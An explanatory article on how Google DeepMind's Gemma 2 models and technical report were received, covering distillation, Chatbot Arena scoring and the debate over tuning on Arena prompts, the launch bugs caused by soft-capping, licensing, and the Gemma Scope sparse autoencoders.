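# How Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models and technical report were received

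## What did Google release, and what did the report claim?

Gemma 2 is a family of three language models that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, released in the summer of 2024. The models take in and produce text, and anyone can download and run them on their own machine. They are the second generation of a line that began in February 2024, and they draw on the same research as Gemini, the models behind Google's own AI products. They are now old, as Google Cloud's developer guide, *Use Gemma open models*, lists Gemma 4. Their release set off an argument over how good they were, and a quieter one over whether Google had tested them well enough to give them away.

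Google released Gemma 2 in two sizes, 9B and 27B, on 27 June 2024. The B stands for billions of parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Google's launch post, *Gemma 2 is now available to researchers and developers*, also promised a model with 2.6 billion parameters. Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) announced its release on 31 July in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, and TNW reported it the same day in *Google DeepMind launches 2B parameter Gemma 2 model* (2024). The announcement called it "Gemma 2 2B", so the "2.6B" of the early documents and the "2B" of the later ones are the same model.

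| Model | Parameters | Training text | Training method | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion tokens | distillation | 31 July 2024 |
| 9B | 9.2 billion | 8 trillion tokens | distillation | 27 June 2024 |
| 27B | 27.2 billion | 13 trillion tokens | ordinary next-token prediction | 27 June 2024 |

A token is a word or part of a word. The figures come from *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report that Google DeepMind's Gemma Team published with the first two models. Its subtitle is "Improving Open Language Models at a Practical Size", and the size is practical in that the 27B model runs at full precision on a single data-centre chip. The team claimed that each model was the best for its size and could compete with models two to three times bigger.

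The Gemma 2 models are open-weight, though Google calls them "open" and much of the press would have called them open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that most developers who publish a model release the weights but not the training code or data. Google did the same with Gemma 2. Its team describes the training text only in general terms, as mostly English and drawn from web documents, code and science articles, and the weights come under Google's own licence. Users can therefore run, alter and inspect the models, but can't rebuild them from scratch. The OECD's *AI openness*, an article on a 2025 report for policymakers, treats openness as a spectrum because a developer can open or close the code, data, documentation and weights separately. By the OECD's count, more than half of the foundation models on the market in 2025 were open-weight.

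Each size comes in two versions. The pretrained version has learned only to continue text, and Google Cloud advises developers not to use it without further tuning. The instruction-tuned version, marked "IT" in the report, was trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation. The team first trained the models on prompts paired with good answers, most of them written by a larger model. It then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this step, a second model, trained on labelled preferences between answers, scores the first model's answers, and the first model is trained to produce answers that score well. The scoring model was about ten times the size of the model being trained, and the team had oriented it more towards conversation, especially over several turns. Finally, the team averaged the weights of models from several runs. People who chatted with Gemma 2 and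 voted on its answers were using these tuned versions.

### Training on a teacher's probabilities

The report's main technical claim concerns the two smaller models. Small models had been improving mostly because developers trained them on more text, and the Gemma Team thought this approach was yielding diminishing returns. By its account, the latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the state of the art by less than one or two per cent. To get more out of each token, the team used knowledge distillation, a technique from 2015.

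In ordinary training a model sees a stretch of text, gives a probability to every token that might come next, and pays a penalty according to how little probability it gave to the token that did come next. Every other token counts simply as wrong. In distillation a larger model, the teacher, also gives a probability to every possible next token, and the smaller model, the student, has to match the whole set. For each position in the text the student's loss is

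loss = − Σ P_teacher(x | context) · log P_student(x | context)

where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the student to make the loss as small as possible.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "floor". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.7 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.89. The lowest possible loss is about 0.80, when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the student can reduce its loss by at most about 0.09.

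Now suppose the sentence in the training data ended in "floor". Ordinary training would raise the student's probability for "floor" above 0.2, based on that one sentence. Distillation lowers it towards 0.1, because that is the probability the teacher assigns after training on a great deal of text. At that single position, the student learns from something like an average over many similar sentences. This is what the team means by using distillation to "simulate training beyond the number of available tokens".

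The team tested distillation by training a 2B model twice on 500 billion tokens, once from scratch and once with a 7B teacher. The model trained from scratch averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, and the distilled one averaged 67.7. The team also trained models of 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters and measured their perplexity, which is roughly a model's uncertainty about the next token expressed as a number of equally likely options. Using the 7B teacher instead of training from scratch lowered perplexity by 2 at every size, from 23 to 21, 19 to 17, and 17 to 15.

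The 7.4-point gap is large, and it is good evidence that distillation helps a small model on a fixed amount of text. It is weaker evidence that distillation saves computing, because the comparison holds the number of tokens equal but leaves out the computing needed to train and run the teacher. The team also doesn't name the three benchmarks beside the result.

There is a question of scale too. The released 2B saw four times as much text as the one in the test, and the report has no from-scratch twin at that length. What the team offers is a comparison with the first Gemma 2B, which had 3 trillion tokens to the new model's 2 trillion and still did worse on average. The team takes this as confirmation that distillation works. But the new model also has a different architecture, so distillation can't take all the credit. (The team says it trained both small models on more than 50 times the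 theoretically optimal amount of text. That looks slightly generous for the 2B: the report elsewhere treats 500 billion tokens as ten times the optimum, which would put 2 trillion at forty.)

Google trained the 27B model, which drew most of the attention, from scratch on 13 trillion tokens. It used no teacher model until instruction tuning, so distillation during pretraining does not explain its performance.

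### What the teacher did, and which model it was

The Gemma Team used a form of distillation in which Google ran a large teacher model over existing text and trained a student model on the teacher's probabilities for the next token at each position. This doesn't require the teacher to generate text. On launch day, a reader on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, assumed that it did, objecting that "generating trillions of outputs from a large teacher model seems insanely expensive" and asking whether Google would have done better to spend the computing on more ordinary training. The mistake is easy to make because people also use "distillation" to mean training a student on text the teacher generates. *Distilling 100B+ Models*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open-weight models, distinguishes the two methods.

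The June version of *Gemma 2* states that the team ran the teacher once and stored only a sampled subset of its probabilities, because the vocabulary has 256,000 entries. At two bytes each, a full set of probabilities for the 9B model's 8 trillion training tokens would fill about four million terabytes.

In the revision of *Gemma 2* dated 2 October 2024, the team replaced this explanation with a remark that Gemini 1.5 also used distillation. The models were already out, so the edit can't reflect a change in how Google trained them, but the report no longer contains the answer to the Hacker News question.

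The reader had a point about the amount of computation. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about six. If the teacher had 27 billion parameters, running it once over 8 trillion tokens took about as much arithmetic as training the 9B model. Another commenter replied that the student generates the text and the teacher scores it token by token. The Gemma Team did use that method, but only later, during instruction tuning.

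The report describes the teacher only as "a large language model". Its account of the 2B test strongly suggests that the teacher was the 27B, because the team says it chose a 7B teacher to keep a ratio similar to "our target distillation from 27B to 9B". Two months after the launch, Ji (2024), a Google technical consultant, wrote in *Gemma explained* that Google had distilled the 2B and the 9B from the 27B. However, Nanda and colleagues wrote that the 2B learned from "larger models", in the plural, and a commenter on Hacker News presumed that the teacher was Gemini.

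These can all be true. The commenter was talking about the answers Google used in instruction tuning, and the report says a "larger model" generated most of those. If that also holds for the 27B, the larger model can't have been a Gemma 2 model, because the 27B is the largest. Most likely, the 27B was the teacher for the smaller models during their main training, and a bigger model, quite possibly a Gemini model, supplied answers for the tuning. But Ji's post is a summary for developers, and the report doesn't identify either teacher.

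### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

The team based its claim to lead the open-weight field partly on Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research group LMSYS ran in 2024. LMSYS introduced the procedure in *Chatbot Arena: Benchmarking LLMs in the Wild with Elo Ratings* (2023). A visitor types any question and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation or vote for the better model, and after the vote the site reveals the names. Only votes cast while the names are hidden count, and nobody checks whether the winning answer was correct. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the group's paper on the site, Chiang and colleagues argue that this procedure brings in varied, fresh questions close to the ones people really ask.

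The scores work like chess ratings. If model A has score R_a and model B has score R_b, the chance that a voter prefers A is

expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

Only the gap between two models' scores affects how often each is expected to win. Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 10 points means winning about 51 per cent of votes, 100 points about 64 per cent, and 400 points about 91 per cent. Many of the leaderboard gaps that people argue over are therefore small, so a model can rank several places above another and still lose almost half of their direct contests.

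At first LMSYS updated the scores after every vote, as chess federations do after every game, and recent votes counted more than old ones. This suits chess players, who improve or decline, better than models whose weights stay fixed. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (December 2023) announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method that uses all the votes at once to find the scores under which those votes would have been most likely. The order of the votes no longer matters, and a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Because the method assumes that a model stays the same, LMSYS also began to list different versions of the same commercial model separately. It had previously pooled the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the older version scored 1201 and the newer 1152, which surprised the group. By the formula, voters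 would choose the older version about 57 per cent of the time.

Any such score is an estimate, and it is especially uncertain when a model is new. LMSYS measures this uncertainty with the bootstrap. It draws many random samples from the recorded votes, recomputes the scores for each sample, and reports the range that contains most of the results. The range narrows roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. For a model facing evenly matched opponents, a rough calculation gives a range of about 22 points either way after 1,000 votes and about 11 after 4,000.

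When two models' score ranges overlap, their order may be due to chance. The site, since renamed Arena, now shows beside each model's rank the best and worst rank it could hold given all the models' ranges. For example, a model at 1200, give or take 15, and another at 1210, give or take 10, count as tied.

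## Did Gemma 2 really beat Llama 3?

Gemma 2 27B beat Llama 3 70B among people voting on Chatbot Arena, though by a margin few voters could have noticed, and scored lower on most of the standard tests in Google's own report. Llama 3 70B, the larger of two open-weight models that Meta released in April 2024, has two and a half times as many parameters, so even a draw would have been a good result for Google.

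The June version of *Gemma 2* claimed that the 27B model set a new state of the art for open-weight models on the Arena, "slightly surpassing" Llama 3 70B and Nvidia's far larger Nemotron-4 340B. It called the result preliminary, and the chart behind it rested on about 1,700 votes. That left a margin of error of roughly 17 points either way, too wide to tell a narrow lead from a tie. The 9B's score was similarly uncertain soon after launch, when a commenter on Hacker News looked it up and found a range of 1170 to 1200 and a rank anywhere from 15th to 25th.

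### A lead of 12 points

More votes made the lead a real one. In the October revision of *Gemma 2*, the 27B has 1218 points (+4/−3) and Llama 3 70B has 1206 (±2). The ranges don't overlap, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the formula for Arena scores shows how little 12 points are worth:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−12/400)) ≈ 0.517

Out of 1,000 votes between the two models, leaving ties aside, Gemma would win about 517 and Llama 483.

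By then Gemma 2 had also lost first place among open-weight models. The same table puts four above the 27B: Llama 3.1 405B (1262), Athene 70B (1245), Llama 3.1 70B (1244) and DeepSeek-V2 (1220). DeepSeek-V2's two-point lead is within the margin of error. But Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released less than four weeks after Gemma 2, leads by 26 points, more than twice Gemma's lead over Llama 3 70B. The team updated the table but kept its sentence about "setting a new state of the art".

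Athene, the most instructive of the four, is Llama 3 70B with further training in conversation by the company Nexusflow. It scores 39 points above the original. Tuning alone can therefore raise an Arena score by more than three times Gemma's 12-point lead over Llama, so that lead doesn't necessarily mean Google had the better underlying model.

The team wrote that the 2B ranked higher than GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, but the ranges for the two models' scores, 1126 (±10) and 1116 (+3/−4), overlap. The team's claims for the 9B are much better supported. It scored 1187, level with Qwen2 72B, an Alibaba model eight times its size. That is 36 points above Llama 3 8B, which means the 9B would win about 55 per cent of votes against it.

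### Benchmarks and first users

The benchmark results in *Gemma 2* mostly favour Llama. Llama 3 70B leads on four of the five tests on which the team compared them: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects (79.2 to 75.2), GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (76.9 to 74.0), and two tests of common sense, HellaSwag (88.0 to 86.4) and Winogrande (85.3 to 83.7). Gemma leads on the science questions of ARC-C, by 71.4 to 68.8. On average Llama is ahead by a point and a half. (The team adds that Gemma managed this on "2/3rds less data", which looks like a slip. Its own introduction cites Meta for a figure of up to 15 trillion tokens, and 13 trillion is about 13 per cent less.)

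These results don't contradict the Arena scores, because they come from the pretrained models, and the team says it is unclear how the differences carry over to the tuned ones. The MMLU gap is wider between the tuned models. The team reports 76.2 for the tuned 27B, while LMSYS's leaderboard data, which connorchenn posted in *Upload leaderboard_table_20240716.csv*, lists Llama 3 70B at 82.0 and Qwen2 72B at 84.2. Different groups may have run the test in different ways, but Gemma was winning Arena votes against models with higher reported MMLU scores.

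The first users split along similar lines. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *gemma-2-27b-it-llamafile*, ran the 27B on his Mac on 2 July and called it "a very capable model". He noted that it ranked 12th on the Arena, one place above Llama 3 70B. On Hacker News, a commenter called lhl had found it "far worse" than Llama 3 70B, especially at reasoning and basic world knowledge. Faulty local versions of the 27B were circulating at the time, but they can't explain this result because lhl had used the version on Google's own site. A second tester found the 27B "not even close" to Llama 3 70B and sometimes worse than Llama 3 8B, but didn't say which version they had run.

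Neither tester published questions or scores, so their verdicts are weak evidence on their own. A third commenter cited the Arena's English ranking, where the 27B was 41 points behind Llama 3 70B, and its ranking for hard English prompts, where it was 15 points behind. The commenter considered only the 41-point gap statistically significant, and attributed Gemma's overall ranking to better training data in other languages.

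That is a good explanation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of the Arena, found that English fell from over 80 per cent of prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50 per cent by January 2025. If English made up 60 per cent in mid-2024, a model 41 points behind in English would have needed to be about 60 points ahead in other languages to draw level. Another early user reported that the 27B was nearly perfect in a few obscure languages, and was amazed that Google hadn't mentioned it. The Gemma Team had in fact played this down, writing that it did not train the models specifically for multilingual performance.

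Llama 3 had a similar weakness. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) had already found that Llama 3 70B's win rate against other top models was highest on open-ended tasks such as brainstorming and writing, and lowest on maths and translation. Llama 3 owed its own Arena ranking largely to charm, which undercuts the argument that it was the solid reasoner and Gemma had beaten it only by being more charming.

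### Harder prompts, and the missing Phi-3

One commenter on the launch thread advised looking at the ranking for hard prompts instead of the overall ranking, since the overall one includes so many creative tasks. There are now enough votes to make that comparison. The table below shows the archived hard-prompts ranking of 16 October 2025 from *Text Arena* (2025) by LMArena, the company that grew out of the LMSYS project. It also shows the overall scores from the revised Gemma report and the scores that LMSYS recorded in July 2024 on Arena-Hard, a fixed test of 500 demanding prompts from Arena users. In that test, an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of an early GPT-4. The first two columns use different scales, so only the gaps within a column are meaningful.

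| Model | Arena, all prompts (2024) | Arena, hard prompts (October 2025) | Arena-Hard, AI judge (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1218 | 1276 ±5 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1206 | 1275 ±5 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 1187 | 1268 ±7 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1187 | 1251 ±6 | no score |
| Llama 3 8B | 1151 | 1214 ±6 | 20.6 |
| Phi-3 medium (14B) | 1122 | 1208 ±8 | 33.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1126 | 1180 ±6 | no score |

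On hard prompts, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3 70B are tied. That is worse for Google than the headline, but much better than lhl's test suggested. The 9B keeps its full lead over Llama 3 8B. The 2B does badly. A later version of GPT-3.5 scores 1222 on the same list and would win about 56 per cent of votes against it.

Phi-3, a family of small models from Microsoft, is in the table because several people on Hacker News complained that Google had left it out of its benchmark comparisons. One said Phi-3 would have "stomped" the 2B. LMSYS does list Phi-3 mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, ahead on MMLU, with 68.8 against 52.2 for the pretrained 2B and 56.1 for the tuned one. Another commenter thought Phi-3 mini also beat the 9B on almost every test, but the 9B scores higher on MMLU, with 71.3.

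Arena voters, however, rated the 2B 10 to 55 points above all three versions of Phi-3 mini, even on hard prompts. Over all prompts, they rated it about level with Phi-3 medium, which is five times its size. Defenders of Gemma replied in the thread that Phi-3 did well on benchmarks but disappointed in use. Leaving Phi-3 out of the benchmark table did make Gemma look better, but if Google had compared the models by Arena ratings, including Phi-3 would have helped Gemma more than leaving it out.

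### Did Gemma win on style?

Voters may also reward long, neatly formatted answers whatever their content. In August 2024 LMSYS began to correct for this, using a method it set out in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. The ordinary calculation explains each vote by the difference in strength between two models. Style control adds terms for the difference in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the term is

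(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large difference and 500 against 520 as a small one. The calculation then estimates how far each feature sways voters and takes that out of the models' scores. Length mattered most by far, with a weight of 0.249 against 0.031 for lists, the next largest. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

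LMSYS printed the corrected ranks of only 20 models, and Gemma 2 wasn't among them. connorchenn's table offers indirect evidence, since it lists the average length of answers on Arena-Hard as 577 tokens for the 27B and 591 for Llama 3 70B. The formula gives −0.012 for those lengths, which is close to zero. If the two models' answers to ordinary voters were also similar in length, length can't explain Gemma's lead. Formatting still might, though its measured effect was small. The October 2025 hard-prompts ranking doesn't help, because LMArena doesn't say on it whether style control applies.

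### The charge of training for the test

The most serious complaint concerned Gemma 2's tuning data. Both versions of *Gemma 2* disclose that this data included "the prompts, but not the answers" from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations that LMSYS had collected from its users and published in 2023. LMSYS, whose site ranked Gemma 2, had therefore also supplied some of the prompts used to tune it.

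On Hacker News, lhl wrote that Google had apparently used reinforcement learning to aim the models at the Arena, and linked to a post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert with the relevant passages highlighted. In the blog post *Gemma-2: Impressive or Just Well-Dressed?*, Nils Durner concluded that the model was just well-dressed. He thought Google had trained it to do well on the same benchmark that Google was citing. He also thought OpenAI might well have done the same with GPT-4o, and that building a "people-pleaser" wasn't wrong in itself, but he worried that the ranking would stop measuring anything except how well a model pleases people.

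A commenter on Hacker News replied that Google had used only the prompts and had not trained on Arena users' replies or preferences. This fits the team's account, which describes the preference data only as labelled and in English and doesn't mention Arena votes. Still, lhl had some basis for the remark, because the team used the same prompts for reinforcement learning as for the first stage of tuning.

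Lhl accepted the correction but still argued that training on Arena questions gives a developer an advantage there that it won't have elsewhere, because users often ask the same questions to compare models. Singh and colleagues later measured this repetition. They found that 7.3 per cent of the prompts the AI company Cohere received through the Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, or about 9 per cent counting near-copies.

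So training on old prompts helps, but there are reasons to doubt that it helped Gemma 2 very much. The set was at least six months old when people began voting on Gemma, and the mix of prompts had been changing. Anyone could download it, including Google's rivals. The strongest reason is that the team tuned Gemma 2 only on English data, so any advantage from familiar prompts should be clearest in English, where the early figures had Gemma trailing. This isn't conclusive, since those figures came from few votes and a style learned in English can carry over into other languages. But critics tended to claim both that Gemma 2 had benefited from old prompts and that it was weak in English, and the second claim is some evidence against the first.

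### The experiment of 2025

Singh and colleagues tested how training on Arena data affects a model's performance. They fine-tuned three versions of a 7B model from Cohere, where many of them worked, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They then used GPT-4o to judge each version against Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena-Hard prompts, and ran MMLU to check general ability.

| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
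|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9 |

The win rate against the same opponent rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, described in the abstract as a relative gain of up to 112 per cent. That increase is worth about 200 points on the Arena's scale. By comparison, Gemma's 12-point lead over Llama 3 looks very easy to gain.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that Arena-Hard isn't representative of the Arena because it is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an AI judge, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had defended the test by citing its 98.6 per cent correlation with the human rankings. Correlation across a whole list can hide large errors about particular models, as it does here. The AI judge put Phi-3 medium well ahead of Llama 3 8B, while voters preferred Llama. It also had Gemma 2 27B beating the early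 GPT-4 and leading Llama 3 70B by 11 percentage points. On hard prompts, human voters put Gemma 23 points behind that GPT-4 and level with Llama 3 70B. LMArena is right that the 200 points wouldn't transfer directly to the Arena.

Even a twentieth of that effect would nearly cover Gemma's lead, though, so the experiment shows that Arena data could have made the difference, but not that it did. Singh and colleagues used samples from Arena battles, whereas Google took prompts from an older public set and had a larger model write most of the answers. Google hasn't disclosed what share of the tuning mix those prompts made up, and 2 per cent would be very different from 70. Nor has it said whether the "internal" data in the mix included prompts it received from Arena users trying its Gemini models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of all Arena data. The direct test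 would be to tune the 27B again without the LMSYS prompts and put both versions to a vote. Only Google could do this properly, and it has published no such comparison.

Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had learned to do well on the Arena without becoming more capable. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, and a short round of tuning probably wouldn't add much to that. The model might instead have become better at answering real people's questions by training on them. Telling these explanations apart would require human judgements on prompts from outside the Arena.

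The best-known finding of *The Leaderboard Illusion* has less bearing on Gemma 2. Singh and colleagues found that a few companies, including Google, could test several private versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best score. Scores are noisy, so the best of many will tend to be too high. LMArena put the effect at around 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, fading as new votes come in. Gemma's lead over Llama 3 was almost exactly that size. But the private testing that Singh and colleagues observed took place in early 2025, and they offer no evidence that Google did it with Gemma 2. A lucky score would also have fallen over time, whereas the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists the 27B at 1220 in March 2025, two points higher than before.

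By then it ranked 59th. Its successor of the same size, Gemma 3 27B, had 1338 points, enough to win about two votes in three against it. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, which shows the same decline without using votes. Epoch AI's *Gemma 2 27B* gives the model a score of 122, slightly below the 125 of an open-weight Alibaba model released three weeks earlier, and its *Gemma 2 9B* gives the smaller model 113. The 27B ranked 13th of the 69 models in the index at its release and 190th of 257 on 24 October 2026.

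## Who built on Gemma 2, and why?

Developers took up Gemma 2 because it was capable for its size and unexpectedly good at languages other than English, though they first had to get the largest model working. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, had a stronger reason to use it because Google also gave away an expensive set of tools for looking inside the model.

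### A faulty launch

In the launch thread on Hacker News, one commenter ran Gemma 2 in Ollama, a popular program for using models at home. The 9B model worked, but the 27B model answered requests for some Python or JavaScript with hundreds of lines of "code-like gobbledegook". Another user said the 27B worked fine in Ollama. A third found both sizes good on short tasks but erratic as the text approached the models' maximum length.

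One cause was a step called logit soft-capping. As a model reads, its attention layers score earlier tokens for their relevance to the current one and turn the scores, called logits, into weights. The final layer scores every token that might come next. Gemma 2 squeezes both kinds of score with the formula

capped score = cap × tanh(score / cap)

where the cap is 50 in the attention layers and 30 in the final layer. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so no score can pass the cap. Small scores barely change, and an attention score of 10 becomes 9.9. Large ones change a great deal. Suppose two earlier tokens score 100 and 120. Without the cap, the second gets practically all the weight, because the weights grow exponentially with the scores. With it, the scores become 48.2 and 49.2, and the weight splits about 27 to 73. A model trained with the cap and run without it may therefore attend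 to the wrong parts of the text.

FlashAttention, the code many libraries used to compute attention quickly, did not support the attention cap. It saves memory by processing the scores in small blocks instead of storing the full table. In the June version of *Gemma 2*, the team said it had removed the cap from two libraries that relied on FlashAttention, Hugging Face's Transformers and vLLM. It had compared the models' output with and without the cap and found the quality "minimally impacted". The team ran all the report's evaluations with the cap on.

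In the note to a fix, preserved as NewReleases' *Make sure we have attention softcapping for "eager" GEMMA2 model*, a Transformers maintainer called soft-capping "a must", mostly for the 27B, and apologised for having deleted it by mistake. The library's "eager" attention code, which is slower and simpler, could have kept the cap all along. In *Default attention to eager implementation*, lysandre, a colleague at Hugging Face, blamed most of Gemma 2's problems on the faster code being the default, and made eager the default instead.

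Daniel and Michael Han (2024), who make the fine-tuning tool Unsloth, reported the most informative test in *2x faster Gemma 2 finetuning + 63% less VRAM*. They tried the 27B with both caps, with each cap alone and with neither, and found that it needed both. The 9B got only somewhat worse without the attention cap. The report doesn't specify which size Google's team tested, so Google's reassurance may have been right about the 9B and wrong about the 27B. The October version of *Gemma 2* omits the passage.

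Ollama ran models through another open-source program, llama.cpp, which had its own faults. Andrei and slaren (2024) added both caps in *llama*, a code change of 29 June, but two days later the 27B model was still not working properly. In a thread started by ngxson (2024), *Investigate gemma 2 generation quality*, a tester asked it to finish an Italian proverb about a cat that goes back to the lard once too often. The model gave the right ending in Google's AI Studio and two other programs, but in llama.cpp it made up an ending and continued in Spanish.

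Contributors traced part of the trouble to the tokenizer, the code that splits text into tokens. It split "discards" into "discard" and "s", while Google's tokenizer splits it into "disc" and "ards", so the model received words split in unfamiliar ways. A separate bug appeared when a conversation outgrew the available space and the program dropped the oldest text. For one user, the output switched abruptly from Java code to an essay on the nature of light. That bug may also explain the complaint on Hacker News about long texts. Ollama 0.1.48 fixed a related bug that made Gemma 2 generate text endlessly when it reached its context limit.

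FlashAttention added soft-capping in version 2.6, released two weeks after Gemma 2, according to the changelog in *flash-attn 2.8.3.post1* (Dao, 2026). Mozilla, which packages models as single files that run on ordinary computers, wrote in *gemma 2 9b it llamafile* that its version of the 27B model could produce responses identical to those on Google's site. So the faults lay in the software around the model, and early bad reviews from people running the 27B at home deserve little weight. Google still bears some blame, because it chose an unusual design and then told users they could do without part of it. It replaced soft-capping with a different technique in Gemma 3.

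### What developers liked and disliked

Once it was working, the 27B model could run on a good personal computer. Its weights take up about 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, but the compressed copy Willison ran on his Mac took up 20.5 GB. One Hacker News commenter liked that Gemma's answers went straight to the code, without an opening line about being happy to help.

Praise for Gemma 2's handling of languages was warmer. The user who found the 27B model nearly perfect in some obscure languages called it the first translation tool of its kind that worked offline at home, and thought even the 9B was usable "in a pinch". The models were trained mostly on English text, but they share Gemini's large vocabulary, which Google designed for many languages. This probably helped, because such a vocabulary splits non-English words into fewer, longer pieces.

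The most common technical complaint was about the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Gemma 2's was 8,192 tokens, while Google's commercial models could handle more than a million. Commenters wanted more room for tasks in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. One also questioned why every other layer could attend to only the latest 4,096 tokens, and a member of the Gemma team replied that this was mostly for speed. The report supports that choice, since cutting those layers' window to 1,024 tokens raised the 9B model's perplexity only from 1.63 to 1.64. But average perplexity can hide failures on the few tokens that depend on something far back in the text. Gemma 3's context window was 16 times as long as Gemma 2's.

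Willison called Gemma 2 "openly licensed (though definitely not open source)". Users had to accept Google's terms before downloading the weights. In March 2025, *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*, a post in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, said such licences slowed adoption because they exposed companies to legal risk and attached conditions to any model fine-tuned from the original. Lambert works on OLMo, a rival family with a more open release, but the objection is practical, since a company's lawyers can reject a model that its engineers like. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, which Lambert expected to "massively boost adoption", but Gemma 2 stayed under the old terms.

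Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* (2026) that earlier Gemma models had suffered from tooling problems and had fine-tuned poorly. The 27B did have tooling problems at launch, but the 9B fine-tuned well in at least one case. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) built their best model in *SimPO*, a paper on training models from people's preferences, by tuning the 9B further. After correction for answer length, it won 72.4 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge. It also ranked first on Chatbot Arena among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

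Google built on the models too. In December 2024 it released PaliGemma 2, which adds an image-processing network to each of the three model sizes so they can answer questions about pictures. Google's ShieldGemma safety filters are also based on Gemma 2.

Downloads of Gemma models had passed 150 million by May 2025, and Hugging Face hosted about 70,000 variants. These figures cover every generation of Gemma, and automated systems can download the same model repeatedly, so they are a poor measure of how many people used Gemma 2.

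### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a model represents a token as a list of numbers, called activations. Gemma 2 2B uses 2,304 numbers per token and the 9B model uses 3,584. Researchers want to work out from these numbers what the model is representing, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes one proposed explanation, called superposition, in which the model has more features to represent than it has numbers, so it stores each feature as an overlapping pattern across many numbers.

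A sparse autoencoder is a separate, very simple network that tries to untangle them. For a list of activations x, it computes

features: f = JumpReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

reconstruction: x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The first line gives each of many thousands of candidate features a strength. JumpReLU sets a strength to zero if it falls below a threshold, which the autoencoder learns separately for each feature. The second line rebuilds the activations by adding up the patterns of the remaining features, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts the W and b values and the thresholds to minimise

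loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many features to make it. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a rougher copy. If the activations for a word in a French address could be rebuilt from features for "French", "place name" and "postal address", the autoencoder would ideally switch on those three and leave thousands of others at zero. To learn what a feature means, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly. The loss doesn't reward features that people can understand, but researchers hope that sparse features will be understandable.

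### What Gemma Scope supplied

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, August 2024) describes a set of ready-made autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 and released along with the 2B model.

| Model | Layers covered | Features per autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, pretrained | all 26 | 16,000 to 1 million |
| 9B, pretrained | all 42 | 16,000 to 1 million |
| 27B, pretrained | 3 of 46 | 131,000 |
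| 9B, instruction-tuned | 3 of 42 | 16,000 or 131,000 |

In the pretrained 2B and 9B models, the autoencoders cover three places in each layer: the output of the attention part, the output of the part that processes each token separately, and the running total passed to the next layer. The main release had more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, though many features probably overlap. Including versions with different levels of sparsity, there were more than 2,000 autoencoders.

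Few outsiders would have had the computing power and storage to do this. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20 per cent as much computing as it took to train GPT-3. By the usual rule of thumb, that is about twice what it took to train Gemma 2 2B. They also stored about 20 pebibytes (some 20 million gigabytes) of activations. The widest autoencoders for the 2B model have about 4.8 billion parameters each, more than the model they were meant to explain.

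Earlier work on modern models had mostly covered a single layer, and some of the best-known studies used private models that outsiders could not examine. Gemma Scope let a student with one graphics card follow a feature through every layer of a model good enough to hold a conversation. Nanda and colleagues pointed out that people could also explore the features on Neuronpedia, a public website, without writing code. The autoencoders came under a permissive Creative Commons licence, which had fewer restrictions than the licence for the models themselves.

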